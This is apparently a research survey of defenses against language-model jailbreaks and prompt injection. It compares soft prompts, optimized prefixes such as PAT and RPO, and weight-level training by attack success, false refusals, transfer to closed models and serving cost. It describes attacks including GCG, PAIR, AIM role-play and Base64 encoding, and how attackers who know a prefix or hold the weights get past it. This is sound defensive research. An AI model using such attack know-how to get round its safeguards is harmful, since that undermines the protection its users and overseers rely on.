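$$\hat{H} = H - \lambda\, M \odot D$$

Here $H$ is the activation vector for a harmful request, $D$ is the average difference between harmful and harmless requests, and $M$ is a mask that keeps the 30% of dimensions where this difference varies least between examples. The strength $\lambda$ is 0.6. Training updates a LoRA adapter on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests. At run time, a second component shifts the activations of requests that only sound harmful toward those of harmless ones.

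The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B, averaged over plain harmful requests and five attacks: GCG, PAIR, hand-written jailbreaks, an automatic template generator and an attack that builds templates by random search. The last column gives the share of 130 harmless requests that sound harmful which the model refused.

| Defense | Changes the weights? | HarmBench | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | False refusals |
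|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 31.8% | 34.9% | 32.6% | 10.0% |
| Soft prompt | No | 14.6% | 23.3% | 15.2% | 30.0% |
| DRO | No | 10.0% | 17.3% | 9.7% | 37.7% |
| LAT | Yes | 21.6% | 28.4% | 18.2% | 37.2% |
| ReFAT | Yes | 18.8% | 19.1% | 16.8% | 29.2% |
| Targeted-LAT | Yes | 5.1% | 16.8% | 7.5% | 44.6% |
| LATPC | Yes | 5.2% | 15.5% | 7.5% | 26.2% |

DRO beat two of the four weight-level methods on all three benchmarks and came close to the other two. This ranking is more credible than LATPC's lead, because Yi and colleagues had an interest in making LATPC look good but no obvious reason to favor DRO over LAT or ReFAT. Much of DRO's advantage comes from the random-search attack, which on HarmBench succeeded 29.6% of the time against DRO, compared with 85.5% against LAT and 88.1% against ReFAT. Without that attack, ReFAT would be slightly ahead of DRO. DRO also lowered the score on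 a factual question test from 52.4 to 40.6, and none of the weight-level methods lowered it by a comparable amount.

Two of LATPC's numbers look doubtful. An ablation in the same paper gives its false refusal rate on Llama-3 as 36.2%, not 26.2%, which would put it level with DRO. The main results give 13.8% for LATPC against the random-search attack on HarmBench, but a table comparing judges gives 30.8% for what appears to be the same result. The other judges in that table give between 26% and 32%. If the higher figure is right, LATPC has no advantage over DRO on that attack.

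Yi and colleagues tested the plain soft prompt, but not DRO, on three other models. Each cell gives the average attack success rate across the same six conditions, followed by the false refusal rate.

| Model | No defense | Soft prompt | ReFAT | LATPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 72.3% / 22.5% | 55.2% / 20.0% | 49.4% / 45.7% | 21.4% / 45.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 23.0% / 13.1% | 21.6% / 28.6% | 12.1% / 23.8% | 8.6% / 33.1% |
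| Qwen2-7B | 48.6% / 28.5% | 42.5% / 14.3% | 46.0% / 31.0% | 35.8% / 29.7% |

LATPC blocked more attacks than the soft prompt on all three models, but it also refused more harmless requests. On Mistral, the soft prompt reduced the success rate of plain harmful requests from 42.1% to 4.4%, almost as low as LATPC's 2.5%. Hand-written jailbreaks still succeeded 66.0% of the time against the soft prompt and 14.5% against LATPC. This is roughly what Petrov and colleagues' theory would predict if Mistral could already refuse plain requests but had never learned to recognize disguised ones. On Gemma, the soft prompt raised the success rate of the random-search attack from 24.5% to 57.9%.

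Neither prefix in the comparison was trained against an attacker, while all four weight-level methods were. The comparison omits PAT and RPO, the prefixes with an inner attack, so some of the advantage of Targeted-LAT and LATPC may come from training against an attacker rather than from changing the weights. Yi and colleagues also give detailed settings for their own adapter but none for the prefixes, and a soft prompt can fail completely with the wrong learning rate, as DefensiveTokens did at 0.01 with a single vector.

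## Transfer to other models

Developers who rent a commercial model through its provider can't compute gradients on it, so they can't train a prefix for it. They can only use one trained on an open model, which Mo and colleagues call the surrogate. Mo and colleagues, like Zhou and colleagues, measured how well their defensive text works on models other than the one they optimized it on.

### Why text moves and vectors don't

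Any chat model can tokenize a text prefix and look up its own embeddings for the tokens, even if it splits the text differently from the model that produced the prefix. Attackers rely on the same property. GCG strings that Mo and colleagues optimized on two Vicuna models got GPT-3.5 to comply with 92% of harmful requests.

A soft prompt skips the token embedding lookup, so its numbers are meaningful only in the model it was trained on. Often they don't even fit other models, because embedding sizes differ. Vicuna-7B uses 4,096 numbers per token, while the larger Vicuna-13B uses 5,120.

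Equal embedding lengths would not solve the problem, because each model learns its own coordinates. Suppose someone multiplies every embedding in a model by a rotation matrix $R$ and adjusts all the layers to compensate. The new model gives exactly the same output for every text, but a soft prompt $P$ from the old model works in it only after the same rotation, as $PR$. Two models trained separately differ by far more than a rotation, and no known matrix converts prompts exactly from one to the other.

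A developer could instead replace each trained vector with the nearest vocabulary token and move the resulting text to another model. DRO's vectors stay so close to their starting text that this would mostly return the original prompt. DefensiveTokens' vectors are over a hundred times as large as ordinary embeddings, so rounding them to tokens would discard nearly all of each vector. However, Yang and colleagues' vectors against prompt leaking seemed to keep working after conversion to tokens, so the loss of effect may not be total for every defense.

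### PAT on models it was not trained on

Mo and colleagues trained a prefix on each of four open models (Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B) and tested it on the others against the GCG, ICA and PAIR attacks. Attack success fell in every combination. The prefix trained on Llama-3-8B cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna-7B from 92% to 2%, almost as low as the 1% that Vicuna's own prefix achieved. Overall, attack success was lowest when a prefix protected the model it was trained on. Transfer worked better between Llama-2 and Llama-3 than between other pairs, which Mo and colleagues attribute to similar architectures and training data.

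GCG is a weak test of transfer because its strings are fragile. SmoothLLM, which randomly alters a tenth of the characters, also cut GCG's success rate to 0% on Vicuna. Any unfamiliar text at the front of the input may therefore cause some of the drop. A random 15-token prefix would have measured that effect, but the experiment did not include one.

For closed models, Mo and colleagues trained one prefix on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together. The search adds up the gradients from both models to shortlist tokens, then picks the candidate with the lowest total loss:

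$$d^\star = \arg\min_{\tilde d}\ \sum_{m} \mathcal{L}_m(\tilde d)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_m$ is PAT's combined loss for refusals and ordinary answers on model $m$. Each gradient has one entry per vocabulary token, regardless of the model's embedding size, so the two can be added. The models need the same tokenizer, since otherwise entry 500 would stand for different tokens in each. This restricts the choice of surrogates, and two Vicuna models are a narrow sample. Mo and colleagues don't report how a prefix optimized on one model performs on the closed models, so it's unclear how much the second surrogate helped.

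With this prefix, GCG's success rate fell from 92% to 4% on GPT-3.5 and from 5% to 0% on GPT-4. The next table shows success rates averaged over GCG, AutoDAN, ICA, PAIR and TAP.

| Defense | GPT-3.5: average ASR | MT-bench | MMLU | GPT-4: average ASR | MT-bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 8.39 | 64.6 | 15.2% | 9.32 | 78.8 |
| ICD | 6.2% | 5.61 | 46.1 | 5.4% | 6.67 | 70.5 |
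| Self-reminder | 6.4% | 5.57 | 54.6 | 4.2% | 6.28 | 75.2 |
| SmoothLLM | 7.8% | 6.85 | 50.5 | 2.4% | 7.56 | 63.5 |
| PAT | 2.6% | 8.06 | 60.8 | 0.8% | 8.77 | 77.3 |

The GCG strings in this test came from the same two Vicuna models on which the prefix was trained against GCG. The results for PAIR, whose prompts are readable text, are better evidence of transfer. The prefix cut PAIR's success rate from 63% to 5% on GPT-3.5 and from 34% to 2% on GPT-4. But a hand-written reminder also cut it to 9% and 4%, respectively.

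PAT's larger advantage here is in usefulness, but that comparison is less trustworthy. The reminder supposedly lowered GPT-4's MT-bench score by three points, though it lowered Llama-2-7B's by only 0.15. The large drop on GPT-4 may be due more to the test setup than to the reminder.

PAT left Vicuna-7B's MT-bench score intact when the prefix was trained on that model, but transferring a prefix to the closed models lowered their scores by 0.33 and 0.55 points. A likely reason is that the loss term for ordinary answers preserves quality only on the models used in training.

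Mo and colleagues also tested the same prefix against five hand-written jailbreaks: the Machiavelli role-play (AIM), a forced opening sentence, a ban on apologies, and requests in Bengali or in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. The prefix cut the average success rate from 18.8% to 1.4% on GPT-3.5 and from 8.8% to 0.8% on GPT-4, while the reminder cut it to 4.8% and 2.2%. The gap was widest for Base64 on GPT-3.5, where PAT cut success from 32% to 2% and the other defenses left it between 11% and 27%. They guess that the prefix carries over between languages and encodings because it is garbled text rather than plain English.

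### RPO's uneven transfer

Zhou and colleagues trained their suffix on Llama-2-7B alone and tested it unchanged on five other models. The table gives attack success rates on JailbreakBench without and with the suffix. The researchers trained the suffix against all three attacks.

| Model | PAIR | GCG | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 82% → 16% | 58% → 0% | 79% → 70% |
| Qwen | 68% → 4% | 11% → 0% | 58% → 45% |
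| Llama-2-13B | 2% → 1% | 0% → 0% | 1% → 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% → 6% | 34% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-4 | 50% → 6% | 1% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The PAIR results are impressive, but the AIM results show a weakness in training on a single well-protected model. AIM never succeeded against Llama-2-7B, so the training had little to correct, and the suffix barely helped the two models that AIM does break. Simply rephrasing the user's input before the model sees it cut AIM's success rate to 15% on Vicuna. Zhou and colleagues attribute the suffix's weak result on Vicuna to that model's lack of safety training.

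The gains are smaller on HarmBench. The average attack success rate fell from 48.0% to 29.6% on Vicuna-13B, from 27.2% to 18.5% on GPT-3.5 and from 19.2% to 15.7% on GPT-4. Nearly two thirds of the improvement on each GPT model came from the GCG attack. Across the other five attacks, GPT-4's average fell only from 18.6% to 17.0%, which is close to no protection.

The same suffix cut PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 by 44 points on JailbreakBench but by less than 3 on HarmBench (33.8% to 31.2%). Zhou and colleagues point to HarmBench's unfamiliar attacks and behaviors, but the suffix was trained against PAIR, so only the behaviors, the judge or the attack's settings can explain this gap. The 6% attack success rate that the paper's abstract reports for GPT-4 is therefore at the favorable end of a wide range.

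The suffix lowered MT-bench by 0.51 points on GPT-3.5 and 0.12 on GPT-4, and MMLU by two points at most.

### A test on newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2022 and 2023, and the newest model in either group's transfer tests is Llama-3-8B, from 2024. *AEGIS* (2025) is a more recent test, though of a different kind of text. It improves attacker and defender prompts against each other over several rounds, with prompt injection as the threat. The researchers tuned the defense prompt on GPT-4.1-mini and then tested it unchanged on three other models. The table shows the true positive rate, the share of attacks that the defense caught.

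| Model | Before training | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, used for tuning | 8% | 78% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 91% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4% | 21% | 39% |

More training on the source model helped every target, but by very different amounts. The prompt worked better on Gemini 2.5 Flash than on the source model, and worst on GPT-4.1-nano, which is in the same family as the source. So the target's capability seems to have mattered more than its relation to the source. With the untrained prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash already caught 62% of attacks, so transfer accounts for less of its final score. These rates don't count false alarms on the target models, so a prompt that flagged everything would score 100%.

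### Defensive Prompt Patch

Unreadable tokens are not the only kind of optimized text. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Prompt Patch*, search for a readable sentence to put after the user's message. They start from a hand-written sentence, have GPT-4 produce variants, and score each variant $d$ on pairs of jailbroken requests $\tilde u$ with refusals $s$ and ordinary requests $b$ with helpful answers $h$:

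$$S(d) = \alpha \log p(s \mid \tilde u, d) + \beta \log p(h \mid b, d)$$

A genetic algorithm keeps the best variants, swaps words for synonyms, exchanges sentences between variants, and has GPT-4 rewrite some of them. The weights were set to $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 10$ for Llama-2-7B, which already refuses readily, and reversed for Mistral-7B. Taking all the target refusals from Llama-2 avoids PAT's problem of collecting targets from a model that may not refuse.

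The table gives the average success rate over six attacks, followed by the win rate against an older OpenAI model. Goal prioritization is a long hand-written prompt with worked examples.

| Defense | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% / 81.4 | 98.5% / 90.3 |
| Self-reminder | 6.3% / 64.8 | 48.2% / 88.8 |
| Goal prioritization | 10.0% / 34.3 | 22.2% / 56.6 |
| RPO | 16.8% / 79.2 | not tested |
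| Defensive Prompt Patch | 3.8% / 83.0 | 2.0% / 75.1 |

The Mistral result is much weaker evidence than it appears. Xiong and colleagues count an attack as failed if the response contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry", and their best patch for Mistral reads "Begin the reply with 'I'm sorry' if the client's query relates to defective components." The patch therefore prompts the model to produce the same words that they count as a refusal. It also lowered Mistral's win rate by 15 points.

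The Llama-2 patch, "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question," is even stranger because it never mentions safety. Both patches are readable, but their wording doesn't explain why they work.

Both patches also cut the success rate of Base64 attacks from 99% to 1% or less. This counts against Mo and colleagues' guess that the protection against encoded requests comes from garbled text, although the phrase test makes these figures uncertain too.

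On Llama-2, averaged over three starting sentences, GCG attacks succeeded 6% of the time when the patch came after the message and 13% when it came before. The average win rates were 76 and 73, but those for patches after the message ranged from 71 to 83, so the difference in usefulness may be chance. Still, readable text after the message doesn't seem to reduce usefulness as RPO's tokens and Chen and colleagues' vectors did in that position.

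When Xiong and colleagues published the work in 2025, they changed "Interpretable" in its title to "Generalizable". The procedure generalizes, but they ran it separately for each model. They didn't try the Llama-2 patch on Mistral or the reverse, though they could have done so by copying the text.

RPO's second released suffix was trained on Starling-7B, a model with weaker safety training. On Starling itself, the suffix reduced GCG's success rate only from 100% to 78%, and AutoDAN's from 99% to 98%. If a suffix does this badly on the model it was trained on, poor results on models like Vicuna may be due less to poor transfer than to how little those models refuse without a defense.

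### Translating soft prompts

Researchers have tried to carry soft prompts between models for ordinary language tasks. Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, trained a small network, a projector, to turn a prompt for one model into a prompt for another. It joins the source prompt's vectors into one long row $P^s$ and computes

$$\tilde P^t = W_2\,\sigma(P^s W_1 + b_1) + b_2$$

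where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are what training adjusts. The source was RoBERTa-large and the target T5-XXL, a much larger model with a different architecture.

They compared two ways to train the projector. The first pulls its output toward a prompt already trained on the target model for the same task. The resulting projector reproduced that prompt well but was useless for anything else. The second feeds the projector's output to the target model and trains the projector to lower the error on a task. The table shows accuracy for projectors trained the second way, on tasks not used in their training.

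| Projector trained on | New task | Random prompt | Projected prompt | Prompt trained on T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop reviews | Restaurant reviews | 17.0% | 85.7% | 88.1% |
| Laptop reviews | Movie reviews (IMDB) | 49.7% | 82.9% | 96.5% |
| Laptop reviews | Logical inference (MNLI) | 31.8% | 32.4% | 90.5% |
| Logical inference (MNLI) | Logical inference (SNLI) | 31.9% | 88.2% | 93.4% |
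| Logical inference (MNLI) | Movie reviews (IMDB) | 49.7% | 49.7% | 96.5% |

The projector works on the type of task it was trained on and fails completely on other types. None of Su and colleagues' 17 tasks is a defense, so a projector for defensive vectors would probably need to be trained on one. That training requires gradients through the target model, which rules out closed models. On an open model, a developer could train the defensive vectors directly, so the projector would at best save time.

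*Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023) describes a method that needs no projector. It uses tokens that both models share as anchors and records the cosine similarity between each prompt vector and each anchor's embedding in the source model. For each prompt vector, it then looks for a vector in the target model with the same similarities to that model's embeddings of the anchors.

The vector (3, 4) has cosine similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 with anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the same anchors are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in the target model, the direction with the same similarities is (−0.8, 0.6). The method recovers the rotation without prior knowledge of $R$.

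Matching by cosine similarity can't recover a vector's length, so (−0.8, 0.6) and (−80, 60) match equally well. That could matter for DefensiveTokens, whose vectors are unusually large. It is still unclear whether either method can transfer a defense, and Chen and colleagues trained new vectors for each of their four models.

### When the protected model changes

A provider that updates its model faces a milder version of the same problem. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, so the embedding length stays the same and the coordinates probably change little. If the update changes the weights $\theta$ by a small amount $\Delta$, the defensive loss of the old vectors becomes approximately

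$$\mathcal{L}(P,\theta+\Delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(P,\theta) + \Delta\cdot\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(P,\theta)$$

Training lowers the loss by adjusting the soft prompt $P$, but it does not make the loss insensitive to changes in the model's weights $\theta$. A small weight update in an unrelated direction should do little harm, but an equally small one that makes the model more likely to follow instructions could do a lot, because the prompt vectors rely on abilities the model already has.

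Chen and colleagues kept each model frozen from training through testing, so their results don't show how long a set of vectors stays effective as the model changes. The Toulouse thesis avoided the issue by fine-tuning first and training the vectors afterward. Researchers could test this directly with little effort by fine-tuning a protected model on harmless data and rerunning the injection benchmarks with the old vectors.

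If the old vectors fail, they may still be a good starting point for new ones. Su and colleagues found that starting from a prompt for a similar task sped up training on T5-XXL by up to about fiftyfold, though some tasks saw no speedup.

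## Training cost, serving cost and removal

DefensiveTokens take so little compute to train that a provider could train a new set for every model. Chen and colleagues trained five vectors with one pass over 51,000 examples, which took an hour on four NVIDIA A100 GPUs. They don't say whether the hour includes the time the undefended model needed to write the target answers for those examples. Training five sets and keeping the best would take about 20 GPU-hours.

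### Why a few vectors need as much computation as an adapter

Five vectors have far fewer trained numbers than a LoRA adapter, but Chen and colleagues estimate that both need similar computation, because in both cases the gradient has to travel back through the whole model. In a layer that multiplies its input $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get $b$, the backward pass can involve two products:

$$\nabla_a L = W^\top\, \nabla_b L, \qquad \nabla_W L = (\nabla_b L)\, a^\top$$

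Every method needs the product on the left, which carries the gradient of the loss $L$ toward the input. Only full fine-tuning needs the product on the right, which gives the update for $W$. Counting the forward pass, full fine-tuning requires three multiplications per matrix and soft prompt tuning requires two, so soft prompt tuning saves about a third of the arithmetic. An adapter also leaves $W$ frozen and saves nearly as much. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which trains one to three soft tokens to adapt a vision-language model to object detection, describes the backward pass as the same computation for soft prompts and LoRA.

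The memory saving is larger. The Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for every trained number. At four bytes each, they take up 64 GB for all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, 216 MB for the adapter and 164 KB for five vectors. The backward pass still needs memory for activations, though, and *Sysformer* reports running out of memory with models above 8 billion parameters.

Chen and colleagues did not try to reduce the computation needed for training, because they considered it manageable for a model provider. That seems right even for much larger models. The computation per example grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so training with the same procedure on a 400-billion-parameter model would take about 200 GPU-hours. Weight-level defenses do not take long to train either. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026),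 two of them, MTSA and MUSE, took 5.5 and 4.2 hours.

### Searching for text

A text prefix takes more work, because every update needs the true loss of hundreds of candidates. PAT's settings allow a rough count, if each update scores a single batch of 512 candidates, on 25 prompts for the attack string and on 25 harmful and 25 ordinary ones for the prefix. Over 100 rounds, that makes

$$100 \times 512 \times (25 + 25 + 25) = 3{,}840{,}000$$

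evaluations, each of which is a forward pass through the model. Mo and colleagues write that they generate only one batch of candidates per round to save computation, which supports this assumption. But one could also read their pseudocode as scoring a new batch for each token position in turn. With 20 positions in the attack string and 15 in the prefix, the total would then be 64 million.

Mo and colleagues used one or more A100 GPUs but don't give a running time. As a rough comparison, the DefensiveTokens run took four GPU-hours for 51,000 forward and 51,000 backward passes. At that speed, PAT's 3.84 million forward passes would take about 150 GPU-hours. The real figure is probably much lower, because PAT's requests are short and forward passes alone need less memory, which allows larger batches.

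The same method gives 500 × 64 × 25 = 800,000 evaluations for RPO's search for defensive tokens. This count excludes the GCG and PAIR attacks that RPO regenerates every 50 steps, which could easily take more compute than the search.

### Serving a fixed prefix

At run time, a prefix of five vectors makes the input five positions longer. At each layer, the server caches a key vector and a value vector for every position so that later positions can attend to it. Because nothing comes before a prefix at the very front of the input, its keys and values are the same for every request, and the server can compute them once and reuse them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the keys and values for one position total 65,536 numbers, or about 131 KB at 16-bit precision, so the cache for five vectors takes less than 1 MB.

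Reusing cached activations is harder for a provider that serves both defended and undefended requests. Many applications start every request with the same long system prompt, which the server also caches. DefensiveTokens go before the system prompt and change the activations of everything after them, so the server needs one cached copy of the prompt computed with the vectors and one without. For a 2,000-token system prompt, the second copy adds 262 MB. RPO's suffix leaves the cached system prompt valid, but the server has to process the suffix's 20 tokens again for every request.

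Mo and colleagues call PAT's run-time cost negligible but give no latency figure. The closest measurement is in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, whose method, SafeEnd, adds a fixed safety demonstration to the end of the input. SafeEnd counters attacks that fill the input with dozens of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests.

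On Llama-3.1-8B, with 64 such exchanges in the input, SafeEnd added about 0.05 seconds, ten inserted safety examples about 0.3, a perplexity filter 0.9, and the long goal-prioritization prompt 7.5. A short prefix should add no more than about 0.05 seconds on that model, because a demonstration is usually longer than 20 tokens and the server can't reuse computation for text at the end of the input.

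### Serving a defense that depends on the request

Obidov and colleagues' DDPO also adds very little arithmetic. Its small network does about 4.2 million multiplications per request, compared with about 8 billion per token for an 8-billion-parameter model. DDPO's vector comes after the request, so cached system prompts stay valid. Its main drawback is the engineering work, because the server has to stop at a middle layer, read the activations there and write a new vector before it continues.

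Test-Time Safety Alignment (TSA) is far slower because it searches for better embeddings while the user waits. Each step requires nine complete responses, nine calls to the moderation service, and one more response to check the result. On Llama-3.1-8B, a request that entered the search took 12.2 seconds on average on two RTX A6000 GPUs, although the responses were only 128 tokens long. Longer answers would take proportionally more time. The user also can't see the answer as the model writes it, because the moderation service must score the whole response first.

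Saglam and Kalogerias point out that most requests never trigger the search. They count 218 searches for 2,000 jailbreak prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, which would make the average delay about 1.3 seconds per prompt. However, the moderation service also flagged 218 responses, and a score of 0.1 triggers the search but can be too low for a flag. The true number of searches may therefore be higher.

They also call the moderation service's response time the main limit on speed, but their timings contradict this. On the jailbreak prompts, the service accounted for 14% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 10% to 35% across models. A faster moderation service would therefore leave most of the delay.

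### What the server has to support

Text prefixes work with any server because the developer only has to join two strings. For soft prompts, the provider can add the trained vectors to the model's vocabulary as new special tokens, as Chen and colleagues do. The server then looks them up like any other token's embedding and can process defended and undefended requests in the same batch. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* uses the same approach, and its engine is the base model with a few extra rows in the embedding table.

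Some models use the same embedding table for input and output, and score each possible next token by comparing their activations with that token's row. A defensive token whose row is a hundred times larger than the others could get an extreme score, so the server should block defensive tokens from appearing in responses.

The other option is to send the vectors themselves with each request. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, allows this if the operator enables it. According to vLLM's *prompt embeds*, a request to its text-completion interface can combine vectors and text, and the server always puts the vectors first, which is where DefensiveTokens belong. Five vectors for Llama-3.1-8B add about 55 KB to the request.

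vLLM's chat interface puts the model's usual markers around whatever the request contains, so the vectors would end up after the opening marker. Chen and colleagues trained them to go before that marker and did not test them after it.

Other software supports raw vectors less consistently. According to NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, the company's packaged inference servers accept them only with vLLM, not with TRT-LLM or SGLang. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* describes support on Amazon's own chips, where the scheduler still counts positions, so batching doesn't change.

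vLLM's documentation warns operators to accept raw vectors only from trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape can crash the server. A second reason is that a user who can send vectors can also send adversarial ones, which are easier to optimize than text. NVIDIA describes a safer arrangement, in which a proxy turns the user's text into embeddings before the request reaches the model. A provider could add the defensive vectors in that proxy and let users send only text.

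A LoRA adapter can be served without merging it into the model, so it is more like a prefix than Chen and colleagues suggest. They write that an adapter must be merged to form a new model, but elsewhere in the same paper they mention serving it separately only when a developer needs security. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* lists a setting for loading LoRA adapters.

The adapter and the prefix also add similar amounts of computation during serving. The adapter adds about 0.34% to the arithmetic for every token, which is equivalent to processing 3.4 extra tokens in a 1,000-token request. A five-vector prefix adds five tokens, or almost no computation if the server reuses the cached prefix. The prefix is simpler mainly because the server needs no code for applying different adapters to different requests in a batch.

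| Defense | Extra work per request | What the server must support |
|---|---|---|
| DefensiveTokens | 5 positions, reusable | New vocabulary entries or raw vectors |
| PAT | 15 tokens, reusable | Text |
| RPO | 20 tokens, not reusable | Text |
| DDPO | One small network pass and one position in the later layers | Access to a middle layer |
| TSA | At least ten responses for each request it changes | Raw vectors and a moderation service |
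| LoRA adapter | About 0.34% more arithmetic on every token | Adapter loading |

### Who can leave the defense out

Users of a hosted service can't remove a prefix that the provider adds, because they send only text and the provider's software assembles the input. Someone who downloads the weights assembles the input themselves and can leave out the prefix, which takes no skill and restores the original model exactly.

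How much it matters that a defense can be removed depends on the threat. Against prompt injection, the developer and the user both want the defense to work, so nobody who can remove it has a reason to. Against jailbreaks, a prefix such as PAT protects a hosted model but not one that attackers run on their own computers, because they can remove the prefix.

Chen and colleagues present the switch as a benefit for developers, partly because they don't know how the vectors affect performance beyond the benchmarks they used.

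Being able to switch the vectors off also lets developers omit them by mistake. A developer may treat a company's own database as trusted although it contains reviews and support tickets written by outsiders. Planted text also stays in a conversation after the turn in which the model read it, so dropping the vectors on the next turn exposes the model to it again. Turning the vectors on partway through a conversation is safe but slower, since the server has to recompute all the text that follows them. A provider could reduce the risk of forgetting by including the vectors in the model's default input format, so that developers would have to remove them deliberately.

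Once a provider merges a defense into the weights, nobody can turn it off for individual requests. Someone with the weights can still remove it through further training, or weaken it by accident while training for an unrelated task. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* measured accidental damage to general ability, though not to resistance to attacks. LoRA adapters trained to detect objects in specialized images lost 35% of the original model's accuracy on general questions about images at the adapter size that detected best, and 56% at the largest size. A defense stored in the weights could erode in the same way.

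Someone with a downloaded model may be able to jailbreak it without changing its weights, because a soft prompt like the Adversarial Prompt in Zhao and colleagues' contrastive decoding takes only minutes to train. A weight-level defense therefore makes a determined user with the weights use some extra computation and expertise to misuse the model, while a defensive prefix requires neither.

### Retraining after updates, and use by providers

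Soft prompts may still work after some model updates. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports that soft tokens trained on one version of Alibaba's Qwen model raised the detection score of a newer version by 0.8 points when loaded into it unchanged. On the original model, soft tokens had scored 1.7 to 3.4 points above the various written prompts, so most of the benefit seems to have been lost. The 0.8 points may also be partly chance, because the method's results vary a lot between training runs. The paper gives no comparable result for a defense.

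Retraining is the safer policy and takes only a few GPU-hours for a small model, but testing the new vectors properly can take much more compute. Running GCG for 500 steps with 512 candidates each on the 208 injection cases that Chen and colleagues used requires about 53 million evaluations. A provider with several model sizes would have to repeat the training and testing for each, and a developer who fine-tunes the model for their own product would have to repeat them for the fine-tuned version.

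It is unclear whether any provider uses such vectors. Chen and colleagues describe what DefensiveTokens would offer "if released alongside the model" but report no provider that has released them. Mo and colleagues call PAT "a realistic defense deployed in real life" but describe no deployment. By contrast, Chen and colleagues name GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as commercial models whose weights were trained to rank instructions by priority.

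Serving software's support for raw vectors isn't evidence that anyone uses defensive prefixes, because the feature has other purposes. AWS, for example, mentions image encoders and document retrieval. A provider could also add a prefix on its own servers without disclosing it, so public information may never show whether hosted models use them.

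## Robustness when the attacker knows the defense

PAT's near-zero attack success rates come from attackers who had never seen the prefix. Researchers disagree about how much such a test is worth.

### The dispute over threat models

Mo and colleagues assume the defender is a company that hosts a model and can watch inputs and outputs, process each message before the model sees it, and keep the defense secret. They therefore aim for "grey-box" robustness, where the attacker doesn't know key parts of the defense, and treat robustness against an attacker who knows the whole defense as an ideal.

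Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a defense should be tested against an attacker who knows its design and has ample computing power, so that the test measures the defense and not the attacker's limitations. Security engineers trace the first assumption to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883. Research on image classifiers supports this approach, since variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defenses published at leading conferences. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defense can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, but a defense that can be broken by a GPU cluster in 24 hours doesn't meet that standard.

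Nasr and colleagues are partly answering a different question from Mo and colleagues. They say they want to know whether a defense can be broken, not how hard it is to break. A company that limits messages and closes suspicious accounts also cares how hard it is, because a defense that slows attackers down gives the company time to notice them. Nasr and colleagues concede a similar point about input filters, which they could bypass but still consider useful against unsophisticated attackers. But Mo and colleagues also claim "reliable robustness" for PAT, and that claim needs the harder test of whether PAT can be broken.

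A defensive prefix is also hard to keep secret. A text prefix sits in the same input as the system prompt, and most of the public applications Yang and colleagues tested leaked their system prompts. DefensiveTokens would be public if a provider released them with an open model, and anyone running such a model can leave the prefix out.

Kerckhoffs's rule allows a secret key, as long as the owner can replace it. A provider could publish its training method, treat the 15 tokens as the key, and train new ones after a leak. Obidov and colleagues criticize PAT and RPO for producing tokens that stay fixed after training, and regular replacement would partly address this criticism. But a key only helps if attacks fail without it, and someone who knows the method and the model might find attacks that work against most such prefixes. Mo and colleagues tested attackers who ignored the prefix and attackers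 who had it, but not attackers who knew only the method and the model.

The inventors of prefix defenses disagree about what kind of attacker to assume. Zhou and colleagues assume one who tries jailbreaks until one works and can change any part of the input that users can edit.

### PAT with the prefix revealed

Mo and colleagues ran one test in which the attacker had the model's weights and the defense. The table shows the results alongside their main results for the same four attacks.

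| Attack | Vicuna-7B: no defense | Vicuna-7B: prefix unknown | Vicuna-7B: prefix known | Llama-2-7B: no defense | Llama-2-7B: prefix unknown | Llama-2-7B: prefix known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92% | 1% | 23% | 36% | 0% | 12% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 5% | 37% | 20% | 2% | 9% |
| PAIR | 79% | 1% | 21% | 60% | 1% | 15% |
| TAP | 55% | 2% | 18% | 47% | 1% | 13% |
| Average | 74.5% | 2.3% | 24.8% | 40.8% | 1.0% | 12.3% |

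Knowing the prefix made the attacks more than ten times as successful on both models. PAT still cut the average success rate to about a third of the undefended rate. AutoDAN kept about half of its original success rate, more than any other attack. PAT may be weaker against AutoDAN because it trains against GCG's unreadable strings, while AutoDAN's are readable.

The averages are success rates for an attacker who tries only one of the four attacks, but Zhou and colleagues' attacker would try all of them. If the attacks succeeded independently, at least one would work on 69% of requests to Vicuna and 41% of those to Llama-2. They probably succeed on many of the same requests, so the true figures are likely lower, but they can't be below 37% and 15%, the rates of the best single attacks.

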